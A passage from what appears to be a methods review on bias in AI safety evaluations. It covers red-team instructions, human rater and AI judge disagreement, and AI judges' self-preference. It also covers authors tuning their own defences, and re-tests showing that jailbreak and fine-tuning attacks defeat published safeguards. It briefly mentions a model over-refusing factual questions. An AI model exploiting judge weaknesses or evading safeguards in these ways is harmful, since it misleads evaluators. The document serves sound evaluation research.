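| Risk domain | 3 | 0.046 | 20% |
| Template | 5 | 0.021 | 19% |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions accounts for nearly as much of the variation as the choice of target. For these five targets, their figures support the stronger claim that instructions account for more. The template's 0.021 excludes the variation explained by length, level of detail, examples and definitions. Those four properties account for 6.2% of the total variation, and the target model accounts for about 2%.

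The claim does not extend to other sets of targets. The five targets were all open-weight models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family, and attackers succeeded against them at similar rates. When Feffer and colleagues added one proprietary frontier model, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which would be nearly half of the total variance, while the effects of the instructions barely changed. As with the near-identical filters in the earlier example, the instructions had seemed important partly because the targets were so alike.

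The variances are also very uncertain, because each is estimated from only three or five cases. Even if the five targets were a random sample and their success rates were known exactly, the true variance between models could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. For the three risk domains, the range is from about a quarter to 40 times. The data therefore cannot show whether the target or the risk domain matters more. Naming a different risk also changes both the wording and the harm that the test measures.

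The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than they seem from the number of attacks. Each template either contains examples or does not, so the evidence about examples comes from comparing five templates, which also differ in many other ways.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger AI attacker and a partly different set of targets. Attacks succeeded more often, the variance between templates rose from 0.021 to 0.207, and the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant in the main test. Both effects became highly significant when the researchers removed the template from the analysis. But removing it treats thousands of attacks from five templates as independent evidence, much as older psychotherapy trials treated patients of the same therapist as unrelated. The effects of length and level of detail are more reliable because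 they remained significant with the template included.

For anyone who has to choose between models, the most important result may be that the same change in instructions affected targets differently. These are the success rates for physical harm against two of the five:

| Target model | Broad instructions | Most specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Small | 11.5% | 15.7% |

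When red-teamers received broad instructions, the difference in attack success between Mistral Small and GLM-5.2 was within the margin of error. With specific instructions, attacks succeeded about three times as often on Mistral Small as on GLM-5.2. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggered refusals in GLM-5.2, which has stronger protections. An evaluator who used only broad instructions would have missed a large difference in safety.

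All of these results come from AI attackers, although people wrote the original templates for other people. The wording might matter less for human experts who skim the instructions and rely on experience, and more for crowdworkers who have no ideas of their own and follow the examples closely. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are meant to encourage studies with human red-teamers and cannot replace such studies.

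## How much the people and models that judge answers change the results

Raters can affect a result both when their judgements are used to train the target model and when they score its answers. Their leanings are much harder to remove after training than after scoring.

### From a rater's opinion to a result

Suppose two companies use the same technique to train the same model, which makes crude jokes in 10% of its answers before training. The first company's raters mark these jokes down, so training reduces the share to 2%. The second company's raters don't mind the jokes, and the share stays at 10%. Independent raters who dislike crude jokes then score both models and correctly report five times as many offensive answers from the second. This difference comes entirely from the raters whose judgements trained the models. If the companies had used different techniques, readers would probably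 have credited the first company's technique.

Raters who only score answers do not change the model. If the final raters had tolerated crude jokes, they would have reported no difference, but someone else could have rescored the same answers. Rescoring cannot undo the effect of raters whose judgments were used to train the model, because the model now gives different answers.

### How much human raters differ

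Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell a strict rater from a borderline conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. They also released a second set of 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

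Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters and 101,286 verdicts of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". Their simplest multilevel model had one term for each rater's general strictness and another for each conversation. The published estimates imply that raters accounted for about 28% of the variance, almost as much as the conversations, which accounted for about 32%.

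In this model, an average rater has a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. The chance is 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient. The scoring rule may have widened these gaps, because raters answered up to 24 questions about each conversation and a single "unsafe" answer made the overall verdict unsafe.

The 28% is not directly comparable with the 5% typical of therapists, because it is a share of the variance on a continuous scale assumed to underlie the three verdicts. Such shares are usually higher than shares of the variance in the verdicts themselves.

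In Homan and colleagues' study, raters' backgrounds explained some of their differences, mostly through combinations of traits such as race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity, but there were only ten of them. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Accounting for race, gender, age and education hardly changed the spread between individual raters, so people of similar backgrounds still differed widely.

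Both datasets come from a chatbot of the early 2020s, but more recent studies have found similar disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings about 85% of the time, though this counts differences of just one point on a five-point scale. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied AI-generated images from 1,000 prompts and also found that demographic groups differed in what they considered harmful, depending on the context.

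### Training models on different people's judgements

Researchers have collected feedback from crowds for training, as Kirk and colleagues did for their PRISM dataset in 2024. To compare the influence of the people giving feedback with that of the training method, researchers have to train models on different groups' feedback and also vary the method. Ali and colleagues did both, with seven models of different sizes and designs.

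They trained one version of each model on women's ratings and another on men's, with the same number of ratings from each. They made similar pairs for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters. They trained all of these versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness.

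Men rated the original answers as less toxic than women did, and GPT-4o-mini scored answers from models trained on men's ratings as 3.5 percentage points more toxic than answers from models trained on women's ratings. Training on liberal rather than conservative feedback raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points, and training on White rather than Black raters' feedback raised them by 4.6. Since the same AI judge scored every model, these gaps show that the choice of raters for training can affect a model's results even when a different rater judges its answers.

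In separate experiments, Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. One alternative to DPO was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

| Choice compared | Difference in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 3.5 |
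| Five-point or two-point rating scale | 4.4 |
| Every rating or the majority verdict | 8.4 |
| DPO or GRPO | 13.9 |

In this study, the technique mattered more than the raters' gender. But the results for women and men are averages over many people who disagreed widely within each group, so two small teams of raters could easily differ more. The comparison between DPO and GRPO, by contrast, was between an effective method and one that barely reduced toxicity.

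Ali and colleagues compared the rater groups only under DPO, so nobody knows whether the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's would be larger or smaller under GRPO.

Another limitation is that the AI judge, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, may rate emotional awareness more like liberal raters than conservative ones. If so, a model trained on conservative feedback would score worse even if conservatives preferred it. Testing this would require each group to rate both the models trained on its own feedback and those trained on the other group's.

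### How far a change of AI judge moves the score

Most automated red-teaming relies on AI models to judge the answers, and the effect of changing the judge can range from almost none to very large. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, an October 2026 test of judging methods, the reported success rate of one attack varied from 6% to 88% depending on the AI judge. That range overstates the effect on scoring because the judge's scores also guided the attack, so each judge scored a different set of answers.

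A cleaner test is to have two judges score the same answers. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5.27 million answers and two widely used judges. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, even among four models built from the same base. Because the gap varied, the choice of judge could decide which attack or model looked better. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of tests that attack a model over several turns, the attack success rates from two judges also differed by about 30% on two target models.

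The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions on the same answers from six models. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical order, so changing the wording reversed slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. The reversals were all among the four models ranked between the safest and the least safe. Scores for individual kinds of harm were less stable. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording.

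*Membrane* (2026), which tested a defence for AI agents, replayed all its stored judging requests with an unrelated model. Changing the judge made very little difference on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The two judges agreed more than 99.6% of the time, no reported rate moved by more than 0.3 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Agreement may have been so high partly because much of the judging involved recognising refusals, which is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

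Because comparing judges with each other does not show which is right, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with people. Its researchers attacked four open models in five ways, used a fifth AI judge to pick out the answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The people considered 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing.

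The study shows that AI judges do badly on doubtful answers. It left out every answer that the fifth judge had considered safe, including the plain refusals that most judges would get right, so "coin flip" is too harsh a description of AI judges in general. But doubtful answers often determine an attack success rate, especially when an attack gets many tries.

The Best-of-N attack retries a request with slight variations, up to 10,000 times in this study. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers and is almost certain to flag at least one of 10,000. The attack then counts as a success even though the model never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied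 each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

That correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that a judge missed. The researchers could not estimate how many the fifth judge missed because nobody had labelled the answers it judged safe. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula needs both error rates because it corrects for misses as well as false alarms.

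Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the published results, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was right only 17–30% of the time. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. By contrast, *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts in its tests, and reported its results under several judges. Using several judges can therefore reveal that a result depends on the choice of judge, but agreement between them does not prove that the result is correct.

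### Whether AI judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to score its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. It would matter most when a developer uses its own model to compare that model with a competitor's. Like allegiance bias, it is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high scores may have written better ones.

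Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether an AI judge favors its own answers or scores them highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of three other AI models as the standard and measured how far a judge's scores for its own answers differed from them. This method works only if the three models judge well, and they may have biases of their own.

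One theory of why models prefer their own answers is that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing judges' own answers with other models' answers that were about equally predictable. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on a set of programming tasks, but only 1.03 on a set of medical questions. On the programming tasks, it reached 1.88 when the judge correctly identified an answer as its own.

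Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models select items rather than write text, which removes most stylistic clues. When judges were not told which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after adjustments for quality and strictness. The researchers then labelled selections of equal quality as the judge's own or another's. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

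The two results are compatible. An AI judge may favour an answer because a label or a familiar style makes it look like the judge's own. Hiding the label would then remove only part of the bias when judges score written answers. None of these studies measured attack success rates, so the size of self-preference in red-teaming remains unknown.

### When a difference between raters is not an error

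All of these comparisons treat some verdict as correct, but raters can also differ because they have different values. In one conversation that Homan and colleagues analysed, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

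A majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would judge the conversation unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. Recruiting more White raters would make their majority verdict more stable, but no closer to that of the Black raters.

Aroyo and colleagues treat such differences as diversity and reject the assumption that researchers should remove them by default. On this view, an average hides the people most likely to be hurt, and an evaluation should report how verdicts vary between groups. Ali and colleagues add a practical argument. Training their models on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for training on the majority verdict. Keeping every rating also gave the models more data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings left one label per answer, as majority voting did, and still reduced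 toxicity by 22.9 points.

Beyer and colleagues accept that no universal definition of harm exists, so they want tests that try to break a model's safeguards to measure only how hard it is to make the model depart from its developer's intentions. They recommend using requests that most or all developers consider harmful and leaving out contested ones, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Otherwise, a model could look unsafe merely because its developer chose to allow something the raters disliked.

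This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it leaves contested harms unmeasured. Choosing requests because AI judges handle them well has a similar drawback. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41 such requests, on which average accuracy rose to 70%, but also warns that current evaluations may already favour harms that are easy to judge and overlook subtler ones.

Whether a disagreement between raters means one of them is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Two raters who disagree about whether an answer broke a company's written policy cannot both be right unless the policy is ambiguous. If the evaluator wants to know whether people would find the answer harmful, both can be right, and the evaluator has to decide whose opinions count. Some apparent errors by AI judges occur because the judge and the human raters were answering different questions. In the human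 labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer was marked harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge designed to assess whether an answer would help a criminal would often disagree with those labels without misreading anything.

Giving every conversation the same label, or answering too fast to have read the conversation, suggests carelessness. Disagreeing with other raters is a weaker sign. Homan and colleagues checked raters who disagreed unusually often with the others and excluded those whose response patterns looked unreliable. Excluding raters for disagreement alone could have removed careful people with an uncommon view. An evaluator can also show raters some conversations twice. Raters who contradict their earlier verdicts are probably guessing, but an unpopular verdict given both times is probably sincere.

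AI raters are not yet a good substitute for groups missing from the human panel. *Whose View of Safety?* instructed an AI model to rate images as a member of a particular group would, specifying ethnicity, age and gender. The model's ratings matched that group's poorly with or without the instruction, which improved the match only slightly and inconsistently.

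## When the authors of a method test it themselves

The inventor who rated her own filter could bias the result only through her verdicts on borderline answers. In real evaluations, researchers who test their own method usually control much more. They set up the rival methods, pick the test questions, decide how hard to attack and when to stop, brief the red-teamers and choose the judge. A preference for their own method can influence any of these choices, and papers often don't explain how the researchers made them.

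### Tuning one's own method more than its rivals

The results of most training methods can depend heavily on their settings. A researcher who spends weeks tuning her own method but runs the older ones on their default settings gives hers an advantage unrelated to the idea behind it. Psychotherapy researchers can create the same imbalance by training one group of therapists for longer.

Research on DPO, the training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, suggests how much this could matter. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to DPO and reported advantages for them. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) put these methods into a common framework and tuned them the same way. Many of the advantages disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

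*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO five times each on a small model and found none significantly better than the original. This is weak evidence that no variant is better, because the original's score varied by about 2.3 points from run to run and the test corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. If the variants' scores varied as much, a variant would have needed to win by about six points to count as significant. The study estimates that changing the formula, as most variants do, moves scores by only about one point, so even slightly uneven tuning could produce a gain of that size.

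Neither study recorded how much the original authors had tuned each method. Uneven tuning would explain the lost advantages, but so would a lucky training run or publishing only the variants that seemed to work.

Comparisons between attacks have a similar weakness. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that most authors report an attack's success at a single level of effort, usually the one at which it succeeds most often. One standard older attack looks slow and compute-intensive in such comparisons because people run it with its default number of steps, although it can often succeed with far fewer.

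### Choosing the tests and settings

Most safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many authors use just part of one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and found that authors often explain the selection poorly or not at all. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If the true rate were 50%, an author who tried ten random sets of 50 requests and reported only the best result would, on average, report a rate about 11 points better.

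The test requests can also resemble the material that the authors used to build the defence. A model trained on requests like those in the test will look more robust than it is. Keeping separate requests for training and testing prevents this, but few outsiders can check whether a developer has done so.

An evaluator's choice of settings can change which model scores best, even when the questions stay the same. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models of similar size on five sets of alignment questions. On four of the sets, it used 48 combinations of settings, varying the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. Other evaluators had used or recommended all of these settings. On XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, the combinations produced all six possible rankings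 of the three models. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 23 of the 48 combinations contradicted the most common result for one pair of models.

Fixing one choice in advance sometimes removes this freedom. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA only by the probability a model gave each listed answer, all 12 remaining combinations produced the same ranking of models. On a test about hate speech, though, the same restriction left three rankings. Models further apart in ability would probably change places less often. The study shows what an evaluator with a favourite could do, but not how often anyone does it.

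Before any testing, the people who build the tests decide what to count as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate sets of red-teaming requests. The practitioners' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration or as classifying answers. Some wrote their requests from scratch, while others adapted existing sets or drew on people's conversations with models. The interviewers concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who uses a model and in what context. A developer that builds its own test may therefore leave out the same harms it overlooked when building the safeguard, so the safeguard can pass without addressing them.

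### Deciding when to stop

Researchers who expect their defence to hold may stop attacking it once an attack fails. Papers rarely show this, but one team disclosed something close to it. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. RepNoise is meant to keep a model from answering harmful questions even after someone trains it on harmful material.

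In an appendix, the researchers report that they found a stronger attack that defeated RepNoise. They say they left it out of the main text because they wanted to show conditions under which other methods had been successful. They also left out averages over repeated runs because the results were very sensitive to the random numbers used in training. A careful reader could find all of this, but someone who read only the main text would have formed a more favourable impression of the defence.

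Mistakes in the software can have the same effect as stopping early. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using several reasonable setups that differed in details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that formats a conversation. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the setup. In a separate test on an older model, mishandling an invisible spacing character cut the attack's success by 28% without causing an error message. Researchers will probably look harder for such a mistake when their defence fails than when it seems to work.

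### Instructing the red-teamers and choosing the judge

When people carry out the attacks, the developer usually chooses them, instructs them and sets how long they have. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them run by the companies that had built the models. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to focus on harms that were easy to provoke, so more complex ones may have gone untested. Experts with more time and fewer restrictions explored different risks in more detail.

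A developer can therefore limit what red-teamers find without asking anyone to test the model less thoroughly. The wording of the instructions also affects the results. In Feffer's later experiment with AI attackers, more specific instructions revealed a large gap between two models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers state how many red-teamers came from inside the company, what biases the team might have and what incentives its members had to contribute.

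Authors have just as much freedom over the judge. Beyer and colleagues found that some teams train their own, some write their own instructions for a general-purpose model, and some never say how they judged the answers. A judge that did well in earlier tests may fail on a new method. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that the original checks on these judges did not account for how much attacks change a model's answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several popular judges and having a person check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. This would help most when authors like the result, because they are least likely to question the judge then.

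### What happened when others re-tested published claims

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that inventors of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get round a model's refusals, often greatly exaggerate how well their attacks work. The inventors of one jailbreak reported 43% success against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the same jailbreak, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent, and the full answers about explosives contained nothing usable.

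Five people rated how well the jailbreak had worked in each of 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreaks and four models. Souly and colleagues then compared the median rating with the scores of automated judges, including their own, StrongREJECT, which gives credit only for specific, convincing answers. The table shows results for four of the judges. The middle column gives how much each judge overstated the jailbreaks' success on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last gives the correlation between its ranking of the jailbreaks and the human one.

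| Judge | Overstatement | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT (written rubric) | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success inflated the scores and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain this by their finding that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. An inventor who checks only for refusals will therefore give full credit for useless answers. This need not involve allegiance, since the same scoring method would also inflate the scores of other people's jailbreaks, but an inventor has little incentive to replace it with a stricter one.

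Souly and colleagues had a stake in the result because they had invented StrongREJECT, one of the judges they were testing. HarmBench, another team's judge, did nearly as well in their comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets and that HarmBench remained competitive, so the main result does not seem to depend on who ran the test.

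Claims about defences have fared worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the team reached rates above 90% against most of the 12.

Qi, Wei and colleagues stayed much closer to the original tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They re-tested RepNoise and TAR, a defence that *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced to stop people from restoring a model's knowledge of weapons by training it further. For RepNoise, they used the inventors' model, code, settings and scoring. They changed only the order of the training data, which they shuffled at random, and ran each attack five times.

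The published figures fell within the range of the new results, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them when they switched the shuffling off. But at two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR showed the same pattern. Its inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely, with the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology staying near the 25% expected from guessing. In the new runs, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the original model's level. An accurate report of a single run can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is against an attacker who can try five times.

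Qi and colleagues also tested abilities that the inventors had not, and found losses that would matter to almost any user. The model protected with the newer version of TAR often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

In the newest of these re-tests, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods for making models state fewer falsehoods. None reproduced in full. When they applied each method to the same model, the only real improvement was a very small one on one task. Three of the methods left accuracy on TruthfulQA within two percentage points of the model's original 41.6%, and the other two reduced it to 23.1% and 17.0%.

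The choice of evidence affected scores more than the choice of method did. Checking the models' claims about people against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered most scores by about 20 points and changed the ranking. Each original team had chosen its own starting model, test questions and judge, so any of them could have ended up with a setup that suited its method.

Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with each team's training reward. Only two of the five rewards scored their own method's answers above the others', and one of those did so only because the other methods' answers had the wrong format. This is one result that does not fit the idea that authors choose measures their own method will win.

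### What a failed re-test says about allegiance

The original authors and the people who re-tested their work differed in resources as well as in their stake in the result. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, chose the approach they thought most likely to defeat each defence, and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Few inventors of a defence could match that. The gap between near zero and 90% therefore combines the effects of skill, effort and preference. Separating these effects would require giving the inventors the same resources, or giving a neutral team only the inventors' original budget, and no one has done either.

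Qi and colleagues came closer to holding effort constant, since they got their most damaging result just by running the inventors' own test a few more times. The inventors' preference for their own method might explain why they had not emphasised repeated runs, but so might the cost of computing or a habit carried over from research where an average result is good enough.

The re-testers also chose which claims to examine. Nasr and colleagues picked defences that covered a wide range of techniques. Qi and colleagues picked RepNoise and TAR because both papers stated clearly what the defence should withstand and what would count as failure. This criterion probably favoured careful authors. Other researchers may choose claims they already doubt, and a re-test that confirms a claim is harder to publish. So although nearly every defence in these studies failed, we cannot infer what share of all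 published defences would fail.

Some researchers who re-test methods may also have an allegiance to breaking them. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. Zhang argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Zhang advocates more research on defences and classified the papers by hand, which could have biased the counts, but the difference at security venues is large.

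The re-tests of defences are also not fully independent of one another. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both, and the second paper's stated aim was to send a message that current evaluations are misleading. Some re-testers also had contact with TAR's inventors. The TAR paper thanks five people who later re-tested it, including Carlini, for useful discussions, and Qi and colleagues reported mainly on TAR's newer version because its inventors asked them to.

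A successful attack is fairly strong evidence against a defence even when the researchers wanted it to fail, provided someone checks that the model's answers really were harmful, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand. Wanting to break a defence cannot make a sound one fail, though it can affect which defences researchers attack and how harshly they write about them.

A failure to reproduce a benefit is much weaker evidence, because an unskilled or indifferent team can easily fail. Inventors may get better results because they know their method best, just as some therapists may do better with the therapy they specialise in. Amatya and colleagues trained one method, FactGRPO, for only a tenth of the published steps, and their first attempt left out part of its reward. They trained each method only once on the common model, and only one of the five original teams had replied to their questions.

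FactAlign, another of the five, shows how much this can matter. Its inventors reported a gain of 24.8 points, but the version that Amatya and colleagues trained did 2.6 points worse than its starting model. That version was trained without a collection of general data, and the inventors' own experiments had shown no gain without it. A model the inventors trained and released did beat its starting model, by 2.7 points. The re-test gives good reason to doubt the size of the published gain, but it does not show that the method fails for people who know how to use it.

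### Developers, outside evaluators and auditors

Employees who test their company's own model may face pressures that academic authors do not. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. They concluded that organisational resistance and inertia made red-teaming less effective, and they cite earlier work on how publishing the results could damage a company's reputation. Such pressures can also affect what outsiders see. Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises and found that the organisers of only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

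Letting a competitor run the tests can reduce a developer's influence on the results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the findings that August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks and declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

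Both companies published results that favoured a rival, which is some evidence against a strong bias. But each had developed its tests while working on its own models, and those models may have improved on the problems the tests detect. OpenAI warned that differences in access and each company's familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. Each company also knew the other was about to publish findings about it, which could have encouraged both to be polite.

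Independent organisations have no model of their own to defend, but they need the developer's cooperation. Several of them, for example, had difficulty fully evaluating Claude Fable 5. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. Evaluators that do charge developers also have a financial interest in keeping them as clients.

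Contact with METR is part of a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three researchers. "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

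The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. These accounts do not establish who is right. But if employees become unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator, they will probably tell it less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

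Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. Outside auditors did not invent the safeguards they examine, so they have no work of their own to defend, but they will still depend on the company for access and, if the company pays them directly, for their fees.

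## Estimating allegiance from published comparisons

Someone choosing between two techniques may have only published papers to rely on, many of them by the techniques' inventors. If teams with different stakes have compared the same two techniques, a reader can check whether the winner depends on who ran the comparison. Psychotherapy researchers, including Munder and colleagues, have studied this by relating trial results to the investigators' allegiance. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of AI safety techniques, so the procedure below is a proposal.

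The closest precedent is *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021), which studied ways of cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For 19 pairs of methods, the newer method's inventors had published a comparison, and so had at least one later team that had no part in developing either method. The inventors ranked their own method higher in 18 of the 19 pairs (95%). The later teams also usually ranked the newer method higher, but less often, in 64% of 77 comparisons.

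Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method won, so their result does not show how much to discount an inventor's figures. In machine learning, Shepperd and colleagues recorded which research group produced each result, but not which algorithm the group preferred. A study of drug trials came closer to the design needed here. It examined whether, when two antipsychotics were compared, the winning drug tended to belong to the company that paid for the comparison. Its title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes a circular set of results that no consistent ranking could produce.

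### Collecting the papers

The analyst picks two techniques, X and Y, and looks for every paper that tests both under the same conditions. Keeping to one pair helps address the objection that researchers simply prefer what works, which *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* also raises.

Papers that introduce a third technique and compare it with X and Y can supply neutral comparisons of X and Y. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) suggests using them, but warns that their authors put most of their effort into the new method and may test the others carelessly. Broad comparison studies are another source. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites one that ran 19 attacks against 9 defences and another that ran 9 attacks against 9 defences. An analyst would still have to check whether the researchers who ran these studies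 had ties to the methods they tested.

An estimate of allegiance needs to exclude scores copied from other papers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. If a neutral team copies a method's score from its inventors, counting that paper as neutral hides the allegiance effect.

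Software can do much of the extraction. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers. When six models extracted results from the same table, they copied every number correctly but differed in which rows they included, so a person should set the rule for including rows and check how the model applies it.

### Coding each team's ties

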